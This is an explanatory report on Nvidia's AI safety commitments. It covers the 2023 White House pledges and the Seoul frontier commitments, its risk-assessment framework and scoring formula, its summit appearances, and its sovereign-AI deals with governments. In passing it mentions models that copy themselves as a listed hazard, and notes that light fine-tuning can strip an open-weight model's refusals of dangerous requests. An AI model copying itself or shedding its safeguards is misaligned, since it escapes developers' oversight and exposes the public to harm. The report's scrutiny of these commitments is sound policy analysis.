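# Nvidia at the AI summits: its voluntary safety pledges and its sovereign-AI diplomacy

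## What did Nvidia promise the White House in 2023, and what part has it played at the AI summits?

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most of the world's advanced AI. It introduced the GPU in 1999 to draw computer graphics. In 2006 it added CUDA, programming software that let scientists use the same chips for any job made up of many parallel calculations, and AI researchers found that neural networks are that kind of job. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model whose 2012 results helped start a decade of fast progress, on two Nvidia GPUs. The company now sells whole computing systems. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a March 2026 speech by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a product line that runs from the Blackwell chips then in production to the next platform, Vera Rubin, and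 includes networking equipment and software.

Nvidia also trains its own AI models. A trained model consists of model weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Nvidia's Nemotron language models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes their weights for anyone to download. The safety pledges Nvidia has signed concern its work as a model developer, rather than its role as the supplier of almost everyone else's AI hardware.

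In 2023 the US government wanted some control over AI but had very little law it could use. That July, Michael Depp, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), observed that the administration's work on AI safety had mostly produced nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take Congress and an international agreement. The Biden administration therefore asked companies for promises. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations. O'Brien and Miller, reporting on the July announcement, quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who thought history gave little reason to expect tech companies to keep voluntary pledges.

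### The eight commitments

Nvidia joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments on 12 September 2023, in a second group with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in July. The White House fact sheet from 12 September groups eight commitments under safety, security and trust.

The first pledge is to test AI systems before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. The White House's longer document, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), uses the term red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully. The dangers it lists include help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. For Nvidia, this means red-teaming Nemotron before publishing it. Testing before release matters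 more for an open-weight developer than for most, because the developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

Under the second commitment, companies share information about risks and attempts to get round safeguards with one another, governments, academics and civil society. It covers what models can do and how people misuse them, not who is building what, although a chip supplier could probably tell a government a lot about that.

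The third pledge, to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", is an awkward fit for a company that intends to publish its weights, though it still covers the period before release. The fact sheet adds that companies should release weights only on purpose and after considering the security risks. The fourth pledge is to help outsiders find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties.

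The remaining four commitments come under the heading of trust. Companies promise to mark AI-generated audio and images so users can recognise them, which affects Nvidia only where its models generate audio or images. They promise to publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, which for Nvidia means the technical reports and "model cards" that accompany a release. They also promise to research societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and to build advanced AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Nvidia gives up almost nothing by making the last promise, because it already wants customers such as hospitals and climate modellers.

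None of the eight commitments mentions chips, data centres or customers, so Nvidia could keep all of them and still sell its hardware to anyone the law allowed.

The promises about particular models apply only to those above a certain capability, and the White House changed that threshold between July and September. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. A company that trailed OpenAI could have signed that text without the promises applying to any of its own models for years. The September text, which Nvidia signed, covers models more powerful than the signing company's own current best.

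The September version is stricter for Nvidia because it covers the company's next flagship even if that model is much weaker than GPT-4. But it excludes any model weaker than Nvidia's own best, however widely people use it, and each new flagship raises the threshold for the next.

The drafters also loosened some of the language in September. Companies now had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing had to fit with contractual obligations. The drafters also added a line to the preamble recognising that AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles. They seem to have had companies like Nvidia in mind, but the White House never specified a chipmaker's responsibilities.

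Nvidia's own language was slightly weaker than the government's. The White House wrote that the companies "commit", while Nvidia's Ned Finkle wrote in *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety* that the company had "announced support". He listed three of the eight commitments, described them as the ones released in July and did not mention the new scope. The following year, NVIDIA's *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* used the verb "endorsed".

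On the day Nvidia signed, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, was testifying to a Senate subcommittee. By Finkle's account, Dally suggested that checking new and exceptionally large models beyond ChatGPT was a natural job for regulators, and asked senators to weigh regulation against the needs of thousands of smaller developers. So Nvidia accepted a voluntary text that covered its own models while suggesting that lawmakers focus on much larger ones.

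### How much of it can outsiders confirm?

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues carried out the fullest check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. A "yes" required public evidence from the company itself, gathered by 31 December 2024. Two authors scored every item separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. For questions about a specific model, they used each company's flagship, which for Nvidia was Nemotron-4-340B Instruct.

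Nvidia got 15 points out of 30, or 50%. The mean for all companies was 53.3%. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, so Nvidia did slightly better than the companies it signed with, among which only IBM beat it, and a lot worse than those that signed first. OpenAI came top with 83.3% and Apple bottom with 13.3%. The points fell as follows:

| Commitment | Nvidia's points | What earned them | What fell short |
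|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | An internal red team; taking part in the public Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge | Thin coverage of weapons and cyber risks |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | No evidence of non-public information going to governments or other companies |
| Model weight security | 0 of 3 | Nothing | Nvidia offers clients related security services but does not clearly disclose using them on its own models |
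| Third-party reporting | 0 of 2 | Nothing | No evidence of bounties for flaws in its AI |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | Default points, since the flagship makes no audio or images | Not applicable |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 | Reports on capabilities, limits, uses, societal risks and red-teaming results | No safety evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks |
| Societal-risk research | 1 of 4 | NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for keeping chatbots safe and on topic | No evidence on children or trust-and-safety teams; no concrete action on privacy |
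| Society's greatest challenges | 1 of 3 | Partnerships in health care and climate modelling | A certification scheme for educators, too narrow to count |

Ten of Nvidia's fifteen points come from two commitments, public reporting and watermarking, and it did not have to earn the watermarking points. Without the four watermarking items, Nvidia has 11 out of 26, about 42%. Other companies also got unearned points for watermarking, so this percentage can't be used to rank Nvidia against them. On the other six commitments, Nvidia has 5 out of 19.

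Some of the remaining points are also questionable. Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails in April 2023, five months before it signed, so the pledge can hardly have caused it. Nvidia received credit for partnerships in health care and climate modelling, but Amazon was refused the same point because its services in drug development and energy were commercial. It's not obvious that the two cases differ much. Because the scoring covers only a single flagship, it leaves out Picasso, the service through which Nvidia was training models with the picture agency Getty Images in 2023.

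There are decent reasons to discount Nvidia's zero on model weights, even though it sounds like the worst result in the table. Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well without saying so. They also concede that full openness about security can weaken it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. Most of the other signatories also got zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the chart.) Wang and colleagues also think the commitment is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models. That only partly excuses Nvidia, which had trained a 340-billion-parameter model. A better excuse is that Nvidia was going to publish the weights anyway, so theft no longer mattered once they were released.

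The zero for third-party reporting is harder to explain away. A bounty works only if the people who might claim it know it exists. If researchers could not find one covering Nvidia's AI in the company's public documents, a hacker with a flaw to report probably could not have either.

Nvidia could have cleared up much of this by publishing a web page on how its conduct relates to the commitments. Wang and colleagues list eight signatories that have published or discussed this. The list includes Anthropic, which keeps a running tracker, and Salesforce, which signed in the same group as Nvidia, but it does not include Nvidia. The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments, so Nvidia had no deadline for explaining its conduct.

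Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments that Biden's government had asked companies to make. Under their text, the commitments last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The fact sheet is now on an archived website labelled "frozen in time".

### Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

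While Washington was collecting pledges, other governments started a series of international AI safety summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its aim, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Nvidia among the confirmed attendees, along with two other chip designers, Arm and Graphcore. Nvidia was one of 40 industry and related organisations, half of them American according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. The official list names only organisations, and no public record has come to light of whom Nvidia sent or whether that person spoke.

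Nvidia dropped off the list of participants at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The list, in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has 18 entries from industry, including Samsung, SK Telecom, Naver and LG from the host country. Nvidia's absence mattered because industry had to report back at Seoul on its Bletchley promises. According to the UK government's official programme (2024), organisers would ask a limited number of participants at the leaders' session how they were fulfilling those promises. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, promising to publish and follow safety frameworks for severe risks. Nvidia joined the commitments only in 2025.

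It is unclear why Nvidia was missing. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the invitation list as identical to Bletchley's, which would suggest that Nvidia could have attended, but it also describes the companies in the leaders' session as a select group. South Korea held a separate AI Global Forum alongside the summit, and the participants list does not establish whether Nvidia attended that event.

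France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and dropped the word "safety" from the title. No official participant list seems to be public, so Nvidia's part in this summit is the hardest of the four to establish. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), by the trade group USISPF, names prominent guests, including Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, and Sundar Pichai of Google. It names nobody from Nvidia, though USISPF does not claim the list is complete.

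Nvidia's one visible link to the summit was joining a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI, which France launched there with two UN agencies. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) counts 91 partners, 37 of them tech companies. Data Center Dynamics lists Nvidia and AMD as members and adds that the coalition involves no binding or financial commitment. Unlike the White House pledges, the coalition concerns hardware. Huang appeared with President Macron at a trade fair in Paris four months after the summit.

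Huang was due to give a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, and the Indian press treated him as one of its biggest draws. He withdrew on Saturday 14 February, two days before the opening, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won’t attend AI Impact Summit in India* (2026). Nvidia cited "unforeseen circumstances" in a statement quoted in Outlook Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels India AI Summit Visit* (2026). Vishal Dhupar, Nvidia's managing director for South Asia, told people at the summit that Huang had travelled for three weeks straight and "caught a bug", according to Analytics Insight's *NVIDIA Addresses Jensen Huang’s Absence at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, and there is no evidence of another reason.

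Jay Puri, Nvidia's executive vice president of worldwide field operations, led the delegation instead. His role covers sales, business development and partners, according to NDTV. He is the only Nvidia representative named as head of a delegation in the records of any of the four summits.

Nvidia put on almost 15 sessions at the India AI Impact Summit and brought more than 100 partners, according to Dhupar in *NVIDIA’s India AI Impact Summit pre-brief maps a five-layer stack* (Shrikanth G, 2026). In its own post, Nvidia presented its work with the cloud companies Yotta, L&T and E2E Networks as support for the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme worth over $1 billion. Yotta (2026) announced the largest of these projects with firm numbers, a cluster of 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs that would cost more than $2 billion and that it expected to switch on by August 2026. The project also included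 a four-year engagement with Nvidia worth over $1 billion. L&T was to build gigawatt-scale data centres in Chennai and Mumbai. Elets CIO's *India Goes Big on AI* (2026) also reported a plan to invest in start-ups together with venture capital firms, and called Nvidia the summit's star. Computer Weekly reported that big Indian outsourcing firms, including Infosys and Wipro, said they were adopting Nvidia's software to build AI agents.

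Puri made similar points that week at an event run by the broadcaster NDTV. He compared AI to electricity and transport as essential infrastructure, and described it as a cake of five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He also argued, in NDTV's *Open Models Essential For India's Data*, that a country needs open models to control its own AI.

*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) reports a summit declaration backed by 88 countries and international organisations, more than $200 billion in announced investment, and new voluntary commitments for frontier AI companies. It remains unclear whether Nvidia joined those commitments.

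## What does Nvidia's own safety framework require?

The Seoul commitments go further than the White House ones because they include a promise to stop work on a model if its risks can't be kept acceptable. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards will stay below the thresholds. If safeguards can't keep the risk below them, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies also promise to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about how they do it. The preamble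 repeats all eight White House pledges in slightly different words.

Nvidia was not among the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024. The UK government added it on Friday, 7 February 2025, together with the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The Paris summit, which was also the deadline for publishing a safety framework, opened the following Monday. Nvidia does not appear to have explained the timing.

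Nvidia called its framework the *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. It was public by March 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared it with eleven others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It is unclear whether Nvidia met the February deadline. The latest version found is marked as applicable from August 2025. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six other signatories that had not published a framework, including MiniMax and 01.ai.

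### Who has to approve a model?

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the process Nvidia already uses for all its AI products and how it would handle a frontier model. The process starts with a preliminary assessment at the design stage. Staff score the model from 1 to 5 on what it can do, where customers will use it, and how much it does without a human. The highest score becomes the model risk (MR) level. An object detector that counts stock in a shop gets a low level, but one that identifies surgical instruments gets a higher level because a mistake could hurt a patient.

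| MR level | Examples of what puts a model there | What Nvidia requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail or entertainment; object detection; machine translation | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Finance, education or farming; text generation; image synthesis | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Health care, robotics, transport or politics; molecule discovery | Engineers document safeguards and test results, with periodic review |
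| 4 | Defence and security; biometric identification; a wide variety of distinct capabilities; autonomous agents under human oversight | A detailed risk assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; autonomous agents that need no user approval | A detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Simkin and colleagues give only one example of an independent committee, Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, so a model can go through every level without anyone outside the company approving it.

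The framework rates all frontier models MR5. The rating for an ordinary general-purpose language model like Nemotron is much less clear. "Text generation" is MR2, "wide-variety of distinct capabilities" is MR4 and "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" is MR5, and a large language model arguably fits all three descriptions. A strict reader would choose MR5 because the highest score counts, but a lenient one could choose MR2, which would only require the engineers who built the model to document their own test results.

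Ordinary safeguards don't lower a model's risk level. For example, a perception model for self-driving cars stays at MR3 even if it makes no errors. Nvidia can, however, move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them. This can't work for an open-weight model.

Levels 4 and 5 also require the detailed assessment. Staff describe the intended use, identify hazards, score them, choose safeguards, and estimate the residual risk. They record the results in the model card and repeat the assessment if the product or its use changes significantly. If a transport model were put to use in defence, for instance, it would move from MR3 to MR4, and the new version would need approval before release.

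For most products, staff take the hazards from a repository that Nvidia built from incident databases and consultations. Frontier models also need testing against "extreme but plausible scenarios", because nobody knows in advance what they can do. Simkin and colleagues name four hazards that such models may present:

- cyberattacks, including finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
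- persuasion and manipulation, such as disinformation campaigns;
- discrimination at scale.

The list leaves out AI that automates AI research, one of the three threats that company frameworks most often cover, according to METR's December 2025 update. It also leaves out models that copy themselves, although the White House text Nvidia signed in 2023 includes that danger.

### How does Nvidia score a hazard?

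Nvidia scores each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harm that lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict. The lowest possible score is 1 (1 × 1 × 1), and the highest is 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

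Simkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a template in which someone uses adversarial prompts to make a model produce disinformation. The hazard's initial risk score is 49. Nvidia then applies three controls: it blocks toxic prompts to make the hazard less frequent, limits the rate of requests to slow its onset, and adds invisible watermarks to make the output easier to detect. The residual risk is 5. The template doesn't show the factors behind either score. Suppose the disinformation is highly probable (4), permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect because the fault is latent (2), and uniform in its predictability (1). The initial score would then be 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48. If the controls cut frequency to 2, speed of onset to 0.5 and detectability to 0.5, the residual risk would be 2 × (2 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 1) = 7.5.

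The formula can't produce the template's starting score of 49, because 49 is 7 × 7 and no permitted frequency or sum of factors is divisible by 7. The nearest possible score is 48. The final score of 5 is possible, but the three controls can reduce 48 to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts lowers the frequency to 1, which would be hard for a prompt filter to achieve when people are trying to get around it.

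The arithmetic slip doesn't matter much by itself. Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of an individual score provides little insight, and that the scores are useful for comparing risks across models and hazards. But the formula leaves out how many people get hurt, which is a bigger problem for those comparisons. "Severity" includes only how long a harm lasts and how quickly it arrives.

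This formula is poorly suited to picking out severe risks, which are the subject of the Seoul commitments. A reasonable scorer might rate a chatbot's frequent wrong answers as highly probable (4), transient (0.5), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and uniform (1), for a total of 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. A model with a very low probability of helping someone start a pandemic would score 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even with the worst value for every other factor. An engineer who ranked hazards by these scores would deal with the chatbot's wrong answers first.

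### Safeguards and tests

Nvidia lets its engineering teams choose their own safeguards, with more oversight at higher MR levels. Simkin and colleagues say prescribing particular safeguards for each risk would be infeasible given the number and variety of Nvidia's models. The main tool is NeMo Guardrails, the open-source toolkit that also earned Nvidia a point in the White House scoring. It can check what a user types, the documents the model retrieves, the actions it takes with other software, and its output. Other options include filtering the training data, checking the identity of heavy users, capping their requests, and withdrawing a model or rolling it back to an earlier version.

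Many of these controls depend on Nvidia running the model itself. It can cap requests to its own servers, but not to a copy of Nemotron on someone else's computer. Anyone who downloads the model can leave Guardrails off. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. METR writes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

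If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia says it will "initially" restrict the weights to essential personnel. It also says it will restrict fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, in its own NeMo Customizer service. This is a sensible precaution because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, though, people can fine-tune them with other tools. Simkin and colleagues do not say under what conditions Nvidia would publish such a model's weights.

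The tests combine public benchmarks, human red-teaming and automated scanning. Some of the benchmarks directly address the four hazards, such as WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons. Others would have to be modified first. MoleculeNet "could be repurposed" to check whether a model can generate toxic compounds, and the coding benchmark MBPP "would need adaptation" before it could detect malicious code. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few public benchmarks target frontier risks.

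Nvidia is firmest about testing when it describes Garak, an open-source scanner that it runs and supports, as a "highest-priority assessment" before release. Garak attacks a language model with a large, regularly updated collection of known exploits and reports which ones work. It can try far more attacks than a human team, and developers can rerun it whenever the model changes. But it mostly shows how easily an attacker can get past a model's defences, and a model with strong defences could still contain a great deal of knowledge about pathogens. For an open-weight model, that knowledge probably matters more, since a determined user can remove the defences.

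### Does the framework set a limit?

Under the Seoul text, Nvidia should set a level of risk that it would refuse to accept, but its framework sets none. The MR levels determine who must approve a model, and MR5 models can still go ahead with the committee's approval. Simkin and colleagues mention a "maximum permissible harm" that varies with the MR level but never say what it is. They also give no maximum for the residual risk score, so readers can't tell whether the 5 in the disinformation template is a pass.

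The framework is almost as vague about when to stop development. It refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and to risk teams with authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions. It also says Nvidia "can" consider removing or deleting a model as a last resort. It does not specify what finding would make a pause necessary.

METR's comparisons support this reading. In December 2025 it found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment, but that Nvidia's had neither. It credited Nvidia with a condition for halting development, but as evidence it quoted only the sentence about pausing "when necessary". METR had not given Nvidia that credit in March, so either Nvidia added the sentence in between or METR read the document more generously the second time.

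Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed assessment for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nvidia tied for eighth with xAI.

| | Nvidia | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
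| Risk identification | 14% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 23% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Nvidia's weakest area is thresholds. It got 10% for describing a risk tolerance in words and 0% for quantifying one. Stelling and colleagues point out that this would be very easy to fix, because Nvidia already calculates a score after safeguards and could state the number that score must stay below. They also complain that nothing justifies the score's fall from 49 to 5 in the template. Nvidia got 25% on pausing development because the framework does not specify what would trigger a pause.

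Governance is the only area where Nvidia beat the median. It had the highest score of any company for risk culture, 75%, partly for building risk awareness into the daily work of engineers and product managers. It also got 75% for escalation procedures, thanks to a passage about regular safety drills. The escalation score seems generous, because the passage comes in a list of ways to shorten a hazard and explains why drills are useful, but not how often Nvidia holds them or whether it has held any. Nvidia got 0% for internal audit, as did most of the other companies.

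These scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present but didn't judge its quality. The scoring also involves judgement. The standard is deliberately demanding, which is why even Anthropic got only 34%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

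Stelling and colleagues credit Nvidia with "extreme isolation of weight storage", a phrase that does not appear in the August 2025 text of its framework. They probably based at least some of Nvidia's score on an earlier version. If so, the current version may deserve a slightly lower score for security.

### Does Nemotron count as a frontier model?

Nvidia's best defence is that the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models and that it doesn't make any. Simkin and colleagues write that such models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". If so, the promise to stop has never applied to anything Nvidia has built. The missing thresholds would be a less urgent problem, but still a failing, because signatories promised to publish them in advance.

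The defence depends on a change of definition. The Seoul text defines a frontier model as one that can "match or exceed" the most advanced models. Simkin and colleagues use nearly the same sentence but leave out "match", so the model must be one that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Under Nvidia's definition, a model that only equals the best in the world is not a frontier model. The July 2023 White House text had a similar gap, which was closed in the September version that Nvidia signed.

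The change matters more as Nvidia's models improve. In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) released the first details of Nemotron 3, a family of open models in three sizes for building AI agents, and described its collection of models and training materials as "state-of-the-art". On 16 March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition to advance "open, frontier-level foundation models". Its eight founding members, including Mistral AI, Perplexity, Thinking Machines Lab and Black Forest Labs, will help develop a model trained on Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia will base its Nemotron 4 family on that model.

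"Frontier-level" is a marketing term in a press release and doesn't establish how capable the model will be. The statement that Nvidia had no frontier models in development dates from August 2025 and may well have been true then. But if the coalition achieves what it announced, its model will match the best available, and the Seoul commitments will cover it. Under Nvidia's framework, it will count as a frontier model only if it beats every other model. The coalition plans to release the model openly, so Nvidia would need to decide whether it counts as a frontier model before publication.

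On the same day, NVIDIA (2026) expanded its other open model families for robotics and health care, and named the drug company Novo Nordisk among the adopters. The framework classifies robotics, health care and molecule discovery as MR3, a level at which a release needs no approval from outside the engineering team.

### Do California or the EU require more?

Both have now written safety frameworks into their rules. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties fall on large frontier developers, a category with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections including transparency requirements*. These companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to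 the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Stelling and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

Nvidia easily exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold. But whether the law applies also depends on how much computing power a developer uses for training, and according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it is aimed at those who use "an extraordinarily high amount". It is unclear whether any Nemotron model qualifies. Nvidia is not known to have published a framework specifically under SB 53, and the August 2025 document does not mention the law.

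If SB 53 does apply to Nvidia, the company would need to revise its existing framework. The law requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, which includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Nvidia has no such thresholds, and its risk formula does not include casualties or cost.

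The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and signing it gives a company a simpler way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, asks for measurable risk tiers and allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not list Nvidia as a signatory, though the Commission updates the list as it confirms new signatures. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, two members of Nvidia's coalition. Without signing, Nvidia would have to show in some other way that any model covered by the Act complies with it.

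## What is Huang offering governments as "sovereign AI"?

The European governments behind those rules are also potential customers. Huang offers them, and governments elsewhere, sovereign AI, the idea that a country should have its own AI infrastructure, data and models. In *What Is Sovereign AI?*, a February 2024 post on Nvidia's blog, Lee defined it as a nation's ability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks".

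Huang was already promoting the idea to investors on Nvidia's earnings call of 21 November 2023, the date given in MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). The Stack quotes him as saying that Nvidia was working with India's government on its sovereign AI infrastructure, and that the French company Scaleway was building a regional AI cloud. Nvidia estimated the market at several billion dollars over the next few years. The Stack attributes that estimate to Huang, but VentureBeat attributes it to a woman, probably Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress.

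Huang made his most prominent case to governments for sovereign AI at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024, in a conversation with the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama. Zawya reported that he argued a country's data contains its culture, history and common sense, so the country should refine that data into its own "national intelligence". "You cannot allow that to be done by other people," he said, according to BusinessLive (2024).

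Al Olama asked Huang what he would do as the leader of a developing country. Huang said he would build infrastructure and train a large language model on the country's language and data. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he added, as quoted in Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, another post on the company's blog. This was optimistic, given the $2 billion price of Yotta's planned cluster in India. A poor country could adapt an existing open model for far less, but that is a more modest project than Huang described.

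Nvidia has since removed the word "sovereign" from some of its material. Caulfield's post was originally titled "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI". Nvidia later shortened the headline to "Every Country Needs AI" and replaced "sovereign AI" in the text with "AI adapted for each country". Nvidia doesn't appear to have explained the change, and Huang still talks about sovereignty in his speeches.

The word is also missing from the company's current advice to governments, NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, although much of the text comes from Lee's post. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reported on it on 7 July 2026. It lists five ingredients of a national strategy:

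- an "AI imperative", meaning that the country treats domestic AI as critical to its economy, security and culture;
- a workforce with AI skills, and basic AI literacy among everyone else;
- models trained on local data and run on local infrastructure, "subject only to local laws";
- a local ecosystem of investors, developers, start-ups and customers;
- AI factories, Nvidia's name for data centres built to train and run AI, which local organisations own, operate and govern.

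Nvidia helps with all five, but it makes its money mainly from the AI factories.

### Who pays, and who owns what?

Nvidia describes two common arrangements. A government can buy and run an AI cloud with a state-owned telecoms company or utility, or it can sponsor a local cloud company that rents computing power to public and private users. As an example of the first, Moro Hub, part of Dubai's state electricity and water authority, agreed on the day Huang spoke in Dubai to build a data centre with Nvidia.

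The local operator buys the chips and pays for the building and electricity. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, networking equipment, software and data centre designs, and often trains local engineers. It sometimes also buys shares in local AI companies.

A country can keep its data at home. It can own a model that its researchers train from scratch, and it can keep and alter a copy of an open-weight model like Nemotron without asking Nvidia. But Nvidia still owns the chip designs and the CUDA software. When the chips become outdated, the operator has to buy more from Nvidia or adapt its software to a competitor's chips.

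A project can be called "sovereign" even if the state owns none of it. Private companies own most of the projects below, and the government's role ranges from paying for some of the work to giving a speech at the launch.

### Japan and India

By the time of the Dubai speech, Huang had spent six months meeting leaders in Canada, France, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, according to Caulfield. He met Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi in September 2023 and Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida that December. He returned to Tokyo in April 2025 to meet Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba.

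Japan's plans covered training workers, developing Japanese language models and using AI to respond to natural disasters. Lee wrote that public-private partnerships were encouraging SoftBank, the telecoms and investment group, to work with Nvidia on a network of AI factories and an AI platform for 5G and 6G networks. In India, Tata was building "large-scale AI infrastructure" with Nvidia's GH200 chips, and Reliance was going to develop a language model trained on the country's many languages. Lee gave no number of chips, amount of power or completion date for any of these projects, so it's hard to check whether the companies delivered what they promised.

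In July 2026, Nvidia chose Sarvam, rather than Tata or Reliance, as its Indian success story. Nvidia says Sarvam's platform runs entirely on Indian infrastructure with Nvidia GPUs and provides models and voice agents for the country's 22 official languages. This choice doesn't mean Tata and Reliance built nothing. India's largest recent commitments came at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which Huang missed, and Yotta's cluster was still only planned then.

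### The Gulf

Two of the biggest sovereign AI projects date from May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it would build AI factories with Nvidia's chips. The United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build.

Neither project could import Nvidia's advanced chips without a US export licence. The Commerce Department authorised sales to both Humain and G42 in November 2025, about six months after the announcements, with security and reporting conditions. In its advice to governments, Nvidia promises models "subject only to local laws", but in the Gulf the chips that run them are also subject to American law.

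### Britain, France and Germany

In June 2025, as part of Nvidia's European campaign, Huang shared a stage with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, at London Tech Week, where the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale announced plans to install 14,000 Blackwell GPUs in new British data centres. Nvidia announced further investment in Britain that September, during Trump's state visit.

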